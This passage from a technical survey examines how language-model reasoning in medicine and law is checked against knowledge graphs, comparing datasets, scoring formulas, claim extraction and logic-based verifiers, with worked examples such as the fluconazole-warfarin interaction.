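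This loses the facts that the disc is swollen and that both eyes are affected. Swelling in both eyes is a classic sign of raised pressure inside the skull, which a brain tumor can cause. An unusually pale disc is also abnormal, but it suggests nerve damage. If a rationale wrongly described the patient's discs as pale, the checker could link that phrase to the same node and pass the step. A wrong step that the checker passes is a *missed error*.

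The similarity threshold can also wrongly join terms that look alike but differ in meaning. "Hyperglycemia" and "hypoglycemia" mean high and low blood sugar, but they appear in similar contexts, so an embedding model may place them close together. Step 4 accepts the top candidate regardless of the question. Wu and colleagues don't report how often their links were correct, so it's unclear how common such mistakes are in MedReason. A cautious builder would record whether each match was exact or approximate and treat any verdict that depends on an approximate match as provisional.

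Some questions can't be linked to a graph. Wu and colleagues started with 55,071 questions and got rationales for 45,725. They left out questions where the program found no entity in the question or answer, for instance because the answer was a number. A question about the correct dose of a drug would often be left out for this reason.

### Three ways to get a reference path

Once the entities are linked, a program can search for a path between them. Alternatively, a dataset builder can start with a path and write a question to fit it, or ask experts to set out the reasoning. Four datasets show how these approaches compare. DiReCT covers medicine, and Chen and colleagues later extended it to law as REACT.

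| Dataset | Source of the reference path | Size | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason (Wu and colleagues) | Search between question and answer | 32,682 questions | Doctors in seven specialties compared samples |
| ICD-Bench (Dedhia and colleagues) | Random path, with a question written to fit | 3,675 questions | Two language models |
| DiReCT, medical (Chen and colleagues) | Experts' graph and annotations | 511 hospital notes | Nine physicians annotated; three senior experts verified |
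| REACT, legal part (Chen and colleagues) | Experts' graph and annotations | 86 criminal verdicts | Law master's students annotated, with repeated reviews |

#### Searching between the question and the answer

For each pair of question and answer entities, MedReason's program finds all the shortest paths in PrimeKG. There may be many, so GPT-4o picks up to three that seem most relevant. In the brain tumor case, one path runs from "difficulty walking" through "ataxia", or poor coordination, to "medulloblastoma". The method works with existing exam questions and an existing graph, and Wu and colleagues spent only about $3,600 on GPT-4o for the whole dataset.

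However, the shortest path isn't necessarily the right explanation. Path lengths depend on how people built the graph, as the difference between UMLS and PrimeKG shows. In a graph that links fluconazole directly to warfarin, the search would return that link and leave out the enzyme between them. The path through ataxia is medically reasonable, but it leaves out that the tumor affects walking because it grows in the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement.

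Diagnosis also depends on combinations of findings, but each MedReason path connects only one finding to the answer. Many diseases can cause difficulty walking, so a doctor settles on medulloblastoma by considering the findings together and ruling out other causes. A single path from a symptom to a disease doesn't include that reasoning.

GPT-4o then writes a rationale from the question, the answer and the selected paths. It is allowed to ignore paths that seem irrelevant, so the graph doesn't always support the rationale. It is also told to write as if it had worked out the answer independently, but it was given the answer, so the rationale isn't faithful.

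To check quality, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o try to answer each question using only the rationale, and kept the rationales that led to the correct answer. This reduced the collection from 45,725 to 32,682. But this check is another test of the final answer, so a rationale with false steps can pass it.

The doctors in each of seven specialties judged rationales for more than 25 questions. For each question, they saw a MedReason rationale beside one from the training data for HuatuoGPT-o1, another medical model, and chose the more accurate and understandable one. They chose MedReason's more often in all seven specialties, including every time in gastroenterology and over 80% of the time in dermatology and oncology. This shows that MedReason's rationales were better than the alternative, but not how many of their steps were correct.

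Training on MedReason raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 45.8% to 51.2% across eight tests, compared with 49.9% for the HuatuoGPT-o1 data. But better answers didn't always come with sound reasoning, even in a response that Wu and colleagues present as an example of accurate reasoning. The patient has diabetes, feels full early in meals and vomits food eaten hours before, and a model trained on MedReason correctly chose to add the drug dapagliflozin. However, it called dapagliflozin a DPP-4 inhibitor, when it is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a different class of diabetes drug. It also put semaglutide and sitagliptin in the wrong classes.

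HuatuoGPT-o1 chose the wrong drug for the same patient, but it got all three drug classes right and identified that her symptoms pointed to gastroparesis, in which the stomach empties too slowly. Grading only the answers would favor the other model, which made more pharmacological errors. Looking up each drug's class would have caught that model's mistakes.

#### Writing a question around a path

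Dedhia and colleagues avoided the search by choosing the path first. Their program starts at a node in a graph that combines part of UMLS with DrugBank, a drug database. At each hop, it follows a random outgoing link to a node it has not visited. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, then turns the path into a question about a patient with four possible answers. Another Gemini model writes the reasoning, and two models check whether the answer follows from the path and whether the path supports every claim. Dedhia and colleagues kept a question only if both models approved.

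The resulting test, ICD-Bench, has 245 questions in each of 15 disease categories: 100 with two-hop paths, 100 with three-hop paths, 30 with four-hop paths and 15 with five-hop paths. In each case the builder knows the intended path and can control its length, which makes it easy to measure whether a model can combine several facts. Dedhia and colleagues used the same method to produce 24,000 training questions, and a model trained on them beat much larger models on ICD-Bench.

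A random path through the graph may not form an argument anyone would make. Dedhia and colleagues found that paths of more than three hops often used weak or meaningless relations, so they left these longer paths out of the training questions and kept only the sensible ones for the test. Any error in the graph also carries over into the question and its official answer. One of the checking models had also written the questions.

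A question's correct answer can differ from the endpoint of its path. In one published example, the path runs from pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis (a rare lung disease) through pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs) to nitric oxide as a treatment. But the correct answer is sildenafil, and nitric oxide isn't among the options. Both drugs treat pulmonary hypertension, so the question may be fair, but a checker that required the rationale to end where the path ends would reject the correct answer.

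#### Asking experts to set out the reasoning

The graphs that Chen and colleagues built from clinical guidelines and legal provisions store stages of a decision as well as facts. Formally, each graph is k = (D, P, S, F):

- D is the set of possible diagnoses or judgments at each stage.
- P is the set of premises, such as a symptom or test result.
- S links each premise to the stage it supports.
- F links each stage to the stages that can follow it.

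In the graph for stroke, for example, brief loss of vision in one eye supports only "suspected stroke". A pool of blood in the thalamus, deep in the brain, supports the more specific "hemorrhagic stroke", a stroke caused by bleeding. Given a note with both findings, GPT-4 treated the vision loss as proof of ischemic stroke, the other main type, and understated the importance of the blood. The experts' graph shows that this inference is faulty, whereas an ordinary graph might confirm that vision loss and ischemic stroke are related.

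For each case, the annotators marked the relevant passages and explained which stage each one supported. The resulting references contain an average of 8.5 pieces of evidence for a hospital note and 17.2 for a verdict. They can represent a combination of findings, which a single path can't. The drawbacks are that the annotation requires expert labor and covers only 25 categories of disease, a small part of medicine.

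Expert annotation can also make cases more complete than the ones doctors often have to work with. In 73 of the 511 notes, evidence needed for the final diagnosis was missing, so the annotators added plausible findings. Using the experts' graph, GPT-4 Turbo diagnosed 26% of these cases correctly from the original notes and 59% from the edited ones.

The medical results also show that answers and explanations are only loosely connected. GPT-4 Turbo chose the right diagnosis 61% of the time with the full graph and 64% with only a list of possible diagnoses. But its explanations matched the doctors' better with the graph, scoring 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 with the list. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough.

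The legal part is much smaller and simpler. Each of its eight offenses has a starting charge and two outcomes, conviction and acquittal. Nearly all the published Chinese verdicts were convictions, so Chen and colleagues rewrote some of them to simulate acquittals. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, decided 44% of cases correctly with the experts' graph and 43% with only the outline of stages, a difference of one case out of 86. GPT-4o did worse with the experts' graph (23%) than with the outline (34%). Chen and colleagues conclude that their approach carries over from medicine to law, but these results are weak evidence for that. All of these models are also much less capable than today's best.

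To save labor, Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B fill in graphs from expert-designed templates. The medical graphs recovered 82% of the experts' content, but only 24% of the graphs' own content matched the experts'. The legal graphs recovered 96%, and 62% of their content matched, so an expert reviewing either kind of draft would mostly be deleting content.

### When a sound argument misses the reference path

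Reference paths require a known answer, which a doctor with a new patient doesn't have. In that case, a program has to find the path and the diagnosis together. Gao's DR.KNOWS attempts this by ranking paths that start from the findings in a patient's notes. On public intensive-care records, its best version found 37% of the correct diagnostic concepts, and 19% of the concepts it proposed were correct. The test counted only concepts within two hops of the findings, so the full task is harder. For now, reference paths are mainly useful for testing and training models on questions with known answers.

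A rationale may differ from the reference path and still be sound. In an ICD-Bench question, a woman with a history of migraine has taken a contraceptive containing ethinylestradiol, a form of estrogen, for ten years. A brain scan shows small abnormal spots, and the correct answer is gliosis, a kind of scarring. The reference path goes from ethinylestradiol to stroke to gliosis. The model that Dedhia and colleagues trained gave the right answer, but its rationale was mainly that the woman had migraines, which the estrogen might have worsened and which can accompany small areas of damage from poor blood flow. A checker that required the exact path would mark this rationale down, although it is plausible and uses more of the patient's history.

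The warfarin case has the same problem. If the reference path runs through CYP2C9, a rationale that cites reports of bleeding in patients who took both drugs will not match any of it, even though those reports are direct evidence and some doctors would find them more convincing than the mechanism.

A low match with a reference can therefore mean that the reasoning is bad or only that it is different, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Keeping several reference paths helps, and MedReason keeps up to three for each pair of entities. A checker can also use the reference to locate a possible error and leave the final judgment to a further check, as VeriLLMed does. The most permissive option is to accept any path in the graph that supports the rationale. The builder must then specify which relations count as support, or a path through a node as general as "medication" will be enough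 to pass.

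## Turning a written rationale into steps a graph can confirm

Entity linking finds nodes for the question and the answer, but the rationale between them is still prose. To compare it with triples, a builder can make the model write in a fixed format, let it write freely and extract triples afterwards, or translate each step into formal logic. Three sentences help to show what each choice loses:

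- "Fluconazole does not inhibit CYP2C9." This is false, and only the word "not" makes it so.
- "Warfarin is contraindicated in pregnancy unless the patient has a mechanical heart valve." The exception is part of the rule.
- "Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, which breaks down warfarin." One sentence states two facts.

### Making the model write in a fixed format

Nguyen and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, each a numbered list of short steps followed by "So the answer is" and the answer. They report that nearly every step the models wrote then corresponded to one triple. Their program checks the list as follows:

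1. Beforehand, it writes out every triple in the graph as a short sentence and computes an embedding for it.
2. For each step in the rationale, it finds the ten triples with the most similar embeddings.
3. It scores those ten and keeps the best one.
4. If the best triple for any step scores below 0.7, it records a factual error.
5. Otherwise, it checks that each triple begins where the last one ended.
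6. Finally, it checks that the path reaches the correct answer.

The score in the third stage is a plain average:

score = (text similarity + head match + tail match) / 3

Text similarity is the cosine between the two embeddings. The head and tail matches measure, from 0 to 1, how much of each entity's name appears in the step, allowing for small spelling differences. A rationale is graph-supported only if it passes all the checks.

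Nguyen and colleagues didn't try the formula on medical text, but a medical example is easy to work through by hand. Suppose the question is which blood thinner fluconazole affects by acting on a liver enzyme, and the answer is warfarin. The graph contains only (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) and (CYP2C9, metabolizes, warfarin). The last column below gives the text similarity each step would need to pass.

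| Step | Closest triple | Head match | Tail match | Similarity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9. | (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Fluconazole induces CYP2C9. | (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Fluconazole does not inhibit CYP2C9. | (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Fluconazole inhibits CYP2D6. | (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
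| So the level of warfarin in the blood rises. | (CYP2C9, metabolizes, warfarin) | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |

The three numbers must add up to 2.1 to average 0.7. Two full name matches contribute 2, so a similarity of 0.1 is enough, and sentences that share most of their words will nearly always exceed that. In pharmacology, "induces" means boosting an enzyme, the opposite of "inhibits", yet the step would pass, as would the negated sentence.

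The CYP2D6 row is more worrying because a checker ought to catch this kind of slip. CYP2D6 and CYP2C9 share four of their six characters, which gives a tail match of about 0.67, and two sentences this similar could easily reach 0.43. If the model wrote CYP2D6 in both steps, the program could retrieve both CYP2C9 triples, find that they join, and pass the rationale. It tests the joins between the retrieved triples, not between the model's own words, so it would in effect be checking a corrected version of the rationale.

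The last row has the opposite problem. Its inference is sound but can't pass because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, and this one failure makes the whole rationale fail. The original warfarin rationale would therefore fail on this graph, while a two-step version with the wrong enzyme might pass.

The sentence about pregnancy would pass against (warfarin, contraindicated in, pregnancy) whatever exception it stated, even a false one. The sentence with two facts fails because the program keeps only one triple per step, so the path would be missing a link. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that limit and suggest keeping several triples for each step.

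Their published examples include similar loose matches. A model wrote that the singer Rihanna "was raised in Barbados", and the program matched this to a triple giving her nationality. They list this as correct reasoning. In another example, a model stated that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989. The matching triple has no dates, so the procedure did not check them.

A builder could require the relation to match separately, so that two matching names can't outweigh a mismatched relation. That would stop "induces" from matching "inhibits", but it would also cause false alarms whenever a model wrote "breaks down" and the graph had "metabolizes". The builder would need a list of phrases that count as the same relation and another of phrases that are opposites.

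The fixed format also has drawbacks. On one dataset, fewer than 20% of responses were refusals or ignored the format, but Nguyen and colleagues detected refusals by searching for words such as "cannot", "unknown" and "unclear". In medicine, that rule could discard "patients with this allergy cannot take penicillin" as a refusal.

To test the program, two doctoral students judged 100 ChatGPT responses from the same dataset. The program's F1 score was 89.28 for graph-supported rationales and 90.80 for the rest. When it passed a rationale, the students agreed about 95% of the time, so errors like "induces" for "inhibits" can't have been common in that sample. Such errors are probably less likely in general-knowledge questions than in pharmacology, where many pairs of entities could be linked by opposite relations, such as "treats" and "causes".

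The students also had the reference paths, with instructions to mark reasoning as incorrect if it used an entity or relation outside them. Their judgments therefore show that the program is good at detecting agreement with a reference path, but not how well it separates true steps from false ones.

### What the answer and reasoning scores show

Nguyen and colleagues used 1,421 questions from Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) and 1,813 from GrailQA, two collections of questions answerable from Freebase. Most of the questions need two hops in the graph. The six models date from 2023 and have long been superseded.

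Nguyen and colleagues first tested whether the models could recognize a valid path. They gave each model a question, its answer and a path, and asked whether the path was valid. The invalid paths had a wrong entity, had their triples in the wrong order, or belonged to a different question. With the plainest prompt, the models averaged between 75% and 93% on CWQ, and the researchers concluded that the models have the knowledge needed for valid reasoning.

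That conclusion overrates some of the models. The average gives equal weight to valid paths and to each of the three kinds of invalid path, so a model that always answered "no" would score 75%. Llama 2 scored 78% while accepting only 19% of the valid paths. ChatGPT's results support the conclusion better, since it accepted 70% of the valid paths and rejected at least 93% of each invalid kind.

In the main test, the models wrote their own rationales. The scores below are F1 scores, which count refusals and badly formatted responses against the model.

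| Model | CWQ answer | CWQ reasoning | CWQ gap | GrailQA answer | GrailQA reasoning | GrailQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.45 | 25.18 | 11.27 | 16.35 | 2.12 | 14.23 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.52 | 19.38 | 13.14 | 13.35 | 1.63 | 11.72 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.39 | 27.38 | 13.01 | 18.83 | 2.13 | 16.70 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.50 | 15.92 | 28.58 | 18.26 | 0.95 | 17.31 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.80 | 33.98 | 15.82 | 22.05 | 2.88 | 19.17 |
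| ChatGPT | 49.85 | 37.13 | 12.72 | 23.69 | 4.17 | 19.52 |

The average gap between the answer and reasoning scores was 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA. Better prompts raised most scores but left the gaps about the same.

Some of the gap, possibly a good part of it, comes from the checker's errors. In the students' sample, the checker failed about 16% of the rationales they accepted and wrongly passed a smaller number. If those rates hold for all of ChatGPT's CWQ responses, correcting for them would raise its reasoning score from 37 to about 42 and shrink its gap from 12.7 points to about 7.6. This is a rough estimate from 100 responses.

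A correct answer without a matching path doesn't always mean the reasoning was bad, either. For a question about the present currency of the country that used the cruzado, the model wrote two true steps linking the cruzado to Brazil, then answered "Brazilian real" without a step connecting Brazil to the real. The program correctly failed the rationale as incomplete, though nothing in it was false.

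#### Does the gap grow with model size?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that larger models have larger gaps, perhaps because they know more answers outright and have less need to reason. The GrailQA results mostly fit this, apart from the order of the two smallest models. The CWQ results don't. Vicuna has by far the largest gap there, and ChatGPT, which they treat as the largest model, has the second smallest. (OpenAI has not confirmed the size they give for it, 175 billion parameters.)

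The models also come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. Qwen is the only family tested at two sizes. Its gap hardly changed on CWQ, from 13.14 to 13.01 points, but rose from 11.72 to 16.70 on GrailQA.

Measuring the gap in points also puts accurate models at a disadvantage. Under the stated rule, a graph-supported rationale must reach the correct answer, so the more questions a model answers correctly, the larger its gap can be. Dividing the reasoning score by the answer score gives the share of correct answers that came with a graph-supported rationale. ChatGPT had the highest share on both datasets, with 74% on CWQ and 18% on GrailQA, compared with 69% and 13% for Mistral 7B. These figures don't support the idea that larger models reason worse.

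#### What a score of 1 to 4 percent measures

The reasoning scores on GrailQA run from 0.95 to 4.17, but the setup makes it difficult to tell whether scores this low come from poor reasoning or from a poor match between the written steps and the graph. The models did find these questions hard, and Nguyen and colleagues found more incoherent paths than on CWQ. Still, the scores don't establish that, even when they answered correctly, the models almost never reasoned soundly.

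To keep the graph small, Nguyen and colleagues used only the parts of Freebase that the datasets' own queries returned. Those queries also supplied the reference paths. If a model reached the answer through other true facts, the program would usually find no matching triple and record a factual error. Freebase's relation names, such as "location.country.administrative_divisions", also differ from ordinary English, which may lower the text similarity. The students checked only CWQ responses, so the false-alarm rate on GrailQA is unknown. It is safest to read the score as a count of how often a model answered correctly and also wrote steps resembling the reference path.

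Nobody appears to have repeated this test on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step against text supplied with the question rather than a graph. Among rationales with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This confirms that correct answers often come with bad steps, but it can't show whether the gaps in Nguyen and colleagues' results have narrowed.

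### Extracting triples from free prose

A builder can also let the model answer freely and have a second program extract the factual claims. *A Framework for Explaining LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Shirdel, 2025) describes one such system, AprèsCoT. It retrieves the part of the graph relevant to the question, converts the model's output into triples, and matches those triples to entities and relations in the retrieved part. A user can then see which statements have a counterpart in the graph. *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) describes a similar system that builds a small graph from a model's output and compares it with Wikidata or a supplied document.

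Extraction handles sentences that contain several facts better. A good extractor would turn "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, which breaks down warfarin" into two triples, replacing "which" with "CYP2C9". It can also keep a negation by writing (fluconazole, does not inhibit, CYP2C9). The matching stage must then treat "does not inhibit" as the opposite of "inhibits", and it can make the same mistake as Nguyen and colleagues' formula if it relies on text similarity.

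Conditions are harder to preserve. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, studied how programs split medical answers into short claims. One answer included the advice that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, a doctor may recommend a specialist. FActScore, a widely used method developed on biographies, split this into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." Because the split dropped the "if", a checker could mark the answer as wrong for claiming that the tests are rare, which it never did.

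Huang and colleagues hand-labeled the claims that three methods extracted from three answers. FActScore produced 75 claims, of which 14 were valid and 17 had lost a condition or other essential detail. Their own method, MedScore, uses instructions and examples written for medical text and produced 39 claims, of which 28 were valid and 4 were incomplete. VeriScore, a more selective method, produced 10 claims, of which 9 were valid.

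Three answers are too few for precise error rates, but they show a trade-off. VeriScore's claims were mostly sound because it extracted so few, but a checker can't catch errors in sentences that the extractor drops. Over the full set of 300 answers, VeriScore averaged about 4 claims per answer, compared with nearly 14 for MedScore, and it found no claims in 15% of the answers.

Some extractors deliberately drop material. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, which uses a language model to decide whether each sentence contains anything verifiable. Claimify skips sentences that don't and rewrites mixed sentences to keep only the verifiable part. That makes sense for removing sympathy and small talk from an answer, but in a rationale, connecting words such as "so" and "because" are part of the argument. If an extractor keeps the facts and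 discards those words, a checker can't test whether the conclusion follows.

#### Adding qualifiers to triples

A triple can carry a condition if the format has a place for it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had a population of 64.5 million in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Plain triples either lose the date and the exclusion or need awkward entities such as "France's population of 64.5 million". TriQua keeps (France, has population of, 64.5 million) as the base triple and attaches the date and the exclusion as *qualifiers*. A language model then compares the whole fact with retrieved text and marks which parts are wrong.

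Each base triple and each qualifier counts as one unit, and the score is the share of units that the evidence supports. If only the year is wrong, the population fact gets two thirds of the credit instead of none. Liu and colleagues tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With their main model, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 for a method that uses plain triples and 0.090 for VeriScore. The improvement is small, and biographies contain few of the "if" and "unless" clauses that matter in medicine and law.

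Partial credit can also be misleading in those fields. The statement that healthy adults can safely take up to 40 grams of acetaminophen a day is dangerous, since the usual limit is 4 grams. It would still score one half, because the base triple, that acetaminophen is safe for healthy adults, would be supported and only the dose would be wrong. A medical checker should probably fail the whole step if any qualifier is wrong, but still use the marks to show where the error is.

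Extracting qualifiers from a rationale helps with checking only if the graph stores qualifiers too. Wikidata does, but many graphs store only plain triples. With those graphs, a program could correctly extract "unless the patient has a mechanical heart valve" and still have nothing to compare it with.

One way around this is to check the extracted facts against text. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) has GPT-4o extract the knowledge in each step and turn it into a question. The program retrieves relevant passages from medical textbooks, and GPT-4o judges whether the step agrees with them. The score is the share of steps that agree. Textbooks state conditions and exceptions in full, which triples rarely do. But the verdict depends on a language model's reading of a passage, so the method loses the repeatable lookup that made a graph attractive.

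### Translating steps into logic

First-order logic can express "not", "and", "if" and "for every", so it can represent all three test sentences. For the pregnancy rule, a translator might write:

pregnant(x) ∧ ¬has_mechanical_valve(x) → contraindicated(warfarin, x)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". If the established facts include inhibits(fluconazole, CYP2C9), then ¬inhibits(fluconazole, CYP2C9) contradicts them, even though the two statements look similar.

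Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, use logic to check whole rationales. Their system, VeriCoT, takes the steps in order and keeps a growing set of established statements:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. A solver, a program that tests formulas mechanically, checks whether the established statements contradict it.
3. If they don't, the solver checks whether they imply it.
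4. If they neither contradict nor imply it, the language model looks for further premises in the question, a supplied document or common sense.
5. The solver checks whether the new premises are enough to imply the step.

A step can fail in three ways. It is "untranslatable" if the model can't produce a usable formula, a "contradiction" if it conflicts with the established statements, and "ungrounded" if no suitable premise supports it. Ungrounded steps were the most common failure.

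In their worked example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The rationale states that he is at most 18. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the language model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The next step states that children aged 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. The source document sets the limit at under 21, and the solver accepts the step because everyone aged 18 or younger is also under 21. A lookup that compared 18 with 21 would have found a mismatch.

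Feng and colleagues add that if the step had given Charlie's age as "at most 15", the system would report a contradiction. That isn't quite right, because the added premise sets a maximum of 18, and anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The step would be ungrounded unless another premise gave Charlie a minimum age above 15. The distinction matters because a contradicted step is inconsistent with the premises, while an ungrounded one might still be true.

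Logic also handles the inference that no triple contains. The move from the two stored facts to a higher level of warfarin needs a rule such as:

inhibits(a, e) ∧ metabolizes(e, b) → raises_level(a, b)

The same enzyme *e* has to appear in both facts, so the rule doesn't apply to a rationale that switches enzymes between steps. But the rule as written has no exceptions. A more accurate version would need either conditions about dose and genetics or a weaker conclusion that the level tends to rise.

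#### How often the translation works

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on artificial logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and US tax law questions (SARA).

| Dataset | Rationales that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
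| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check was a useful sign on the puzzles, where it raised the chance of a correct answer by 18 points, but on the biomedical questions it raised that chance by only 3. These figures measure whether the answers were correct, so they don't show how many of the approved rationales were sound.

The low pass rates limit the method's practical use. On the tax questions, about 85% of rationales failed although 80% of the answers were correct. Some of these failures must have come from real gaps in the rationales, and others probably came from a poor translation or a missing premise. A lawyer who received these verdicts would still have to read most of the rationales. Newer models may well translate better.

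Because the language model can add premises, it may also make a bad argument pass the check. Suppose a rationale goes straight from "fluconazole inhibits CYP2D6" to "the level of warfarin rises". The model could add "CYP2D6 breaks down warfarin" as a common-sense premise, and the conclusion would follow. VeriCoT uses a second language model to review the premises, which accepted 93.0% of the common-sense premises on the biomedical questions and 83.9% on the tax questions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system can prove that the formulas follow from the premises, but not that the premises are true or that the formulas match the prose.

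A graph could help here, although VeriCoT doesn't use one. Once the hidden premise about CYP2D6 is explicit, a program can look it up.

#### Combining logic with a graph

In *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, Farrugia and Dingli (2026) built a small system that checks logical formulas against a drug graph. They tested the translation and the graph check separately, using 50 medical claims they wrote themselves.

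LogicLLaMA, an old translation model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.801 out of 1 for how closely its formulas matched the reference formulas. Only 21 of the 50 formulas matched completely, and a formula that is nearly right can have a different meaning. The model scored 0.925 on side effects but only 0.479 on drug interactions, the category that includes the warfarin example. The interaction score is imprecise because it covers only six claims. The model often mistranslated statements that related several entities, and it sometimes turned a simple fact about one drug into a general rule.

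For the graph check, Farrugia and Dingli bypassed the translator and used their own formulas. The graph had 98 triples, each scored for the reliability of its source. The system returned "verified" for 30 claims, "falsified" for 1 and "indeterminate" for 19. It verified all seven of the simplest claims and all nine that joined facts with "and". It couldn't decide any of the twelve claims in the two main conditional categories, such as "patients with renal failure should not receive nephrotoxic drugs" (drugs that damage the kidneys).

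Those twelve claims had correct translations, but the graph had no facts about particular groups of patients. "Indeterminate" is the right verdict under the open-world assumption, and much safer than guessing, but it doesn't help a doctor with the kind of statement that most needs checking. Farrugia and Dingli didn't compare the verdicts with independent expert judgments, so the accuracy of the other 31 is unknown.

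The graph itself can store conditions as separate nodes. *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically. A language model reads a text and creates nodes for entities, categories, rules such as "if A then B", and limits such as a grade average above 3.8. When the program retrieves an entity, it also retrieves the rules and limits attached to it. A language model then removes whatever the question doesn't seem to need and translates the rest into code for a solver.

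SymbolLKG answers questions rather than checking rationales, but a checker could use the same kind of graph. SymbolLKG averaged 78.73% on five tests of logical reasoning, compared with 69.56% for a language model that wrote out its reasoning without a solver. Logic-LM, an earlier system that also uses solvers, did better on two of the five. The tests state their rules in short, tidy passages, but a statute or clinical guideline may scatter its exceptions over many pages. If the language model misses one while building the graph, the solver will apply the incomplete rule to every rationale that depends on it.

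## Finding which step is wrong and in what way

A program that checks a reasoning step against a knowledge graph needs a rule for passing or failing the step. Different rules can give opposite results for the same step and graph.

### Three rules for judging a step

The strictest common rule passes a step only if the graph contains a triple with the same two entities, the same relation and the same direction. A looser rule accepts any relation between the two entities. The loosest accepts a path of any length from one to the other.

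Suppose a graph contains only these five facts (metoprolol is a heart drug):

- (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9)
- (CYP2C9, metabolizes, warfarin)
- (CYP2D6, metabolizes, metoprolol)
- (fluconazole, is a, medication)
- (metoprolol, is a, medication)

If a path may follow links in either direction, the rules give these verdicts:

| Step | Correct? | Exact triple | Any relation | Any path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
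| Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9. | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fluconazole induces CYP2C9. | No | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Fluconazole inhibits CYP2D6. | No | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Fluconazole raises the level of warfarin. | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Fluconazole lowers the level of warfarin. | No | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The exact rule passes no false steps, but it also rejects a sound inference. The path rule passes every step, even the one with the wrong enzyme, because a path runs from fluconazole to "medication" to metoprolol to CYP2D6. No single rule gets all five steps right. A builder could do better by using the exact rule for stored facts and a written inference rule, such as the one about inhibited enzymes, for conclusions.

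Another option is to score the path instead of just passing or failing it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, describe a system called FAITH that does this with UMLS. A language model splits a medical answer into triples, and the program finds the shortest path between each triple's two entities. It labels a claim "unverifiable" if it can't match the entities to the graph. The other claims get this score:

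score = S / [ Σ e^(100 × PR(node)) / u(relation before node) + 1 / u(last relation) ]

S is the average cosine similarity between the relations on the path and the claimed relation. The sum is over the nodes between the path's two ends. PR is a node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph. u measures how strongly a relation on the path is associated with the claimed one elsewhere in the graph.

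With made-up values of 0.8 for S and 0.9 for every u, a direct link scores 0.72. A two-hop path scores 0.34 through an obscure node with a PageRank of 0.001, but only 0.19 through a more central node with a PageRank of 0.01. A path through a central node such as "medication" would therefore score low.

Zhou and colleagues added S because path length can't distinguish a drug's indications from its contraindications. They treat a negative score as a sign of contradiction. But the score can be negative only if S is negative, so text similarity could again cause "induces" to be accepted as a match for "inhibits".

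### When a step is contradicted

Under the open-world assumption, a step that fails these rules is unsupported, not false. A checker can call the step contradicted only if the graph gives a different value for a relation that allows only one, such as a ship's builder, or stores the opposite claim. Most medical relations allow several values, so contradicting a medical step usually requires the opposite claim.

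*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) reports that PrimeKG has 8,642 contraindications and 26,698 indications. PrimeKG also has negative links between diseases and observable features, so it can record that a disease does not cause a certain finding.

A reasoning step may be correct even if the graph stores its apparent opposite. Doctors prescribe carvedilol for stable heart failure but avoid it when the condition suddenly worsens. A graph could therefore correctly list heart failure as both an indication and a contraindication for the drug, and a checker that treated these as contradictory would reject a correct step.

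iBKH seems to contain many such pairs. Su, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Biomedical discovery through the integrative biomedical knowledge hub (iBKH)*, count about 10.4 million links recording that a part of the body expresses a gene, meaning the gene is active there, and 2.8 million recording that it doesn't. Yet they give a total of only 12.2 million. If that total counts each pair once, as it appears to, about a million pairs have both links. The sources may disagree, or the gene may be active only under some conditions.

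Text can also contradict a claim, since an article may state outright that a drug has no effect on an enzyme. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) splits biomedical answers into claims and combines two signals for each: whether retrieved passages support it and whether it is consistent with a graph.

### VeriLLMed's three types of error

iBKH has only one relation between diseases and symptoms, "presents", and no opposite for it. A checker that uses this part of the graph can find that a step has no support, but not that it is contradicted. Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLMed*, built such a checker into a visual tool that helps developers find recurring faults in a model's diagnoses.

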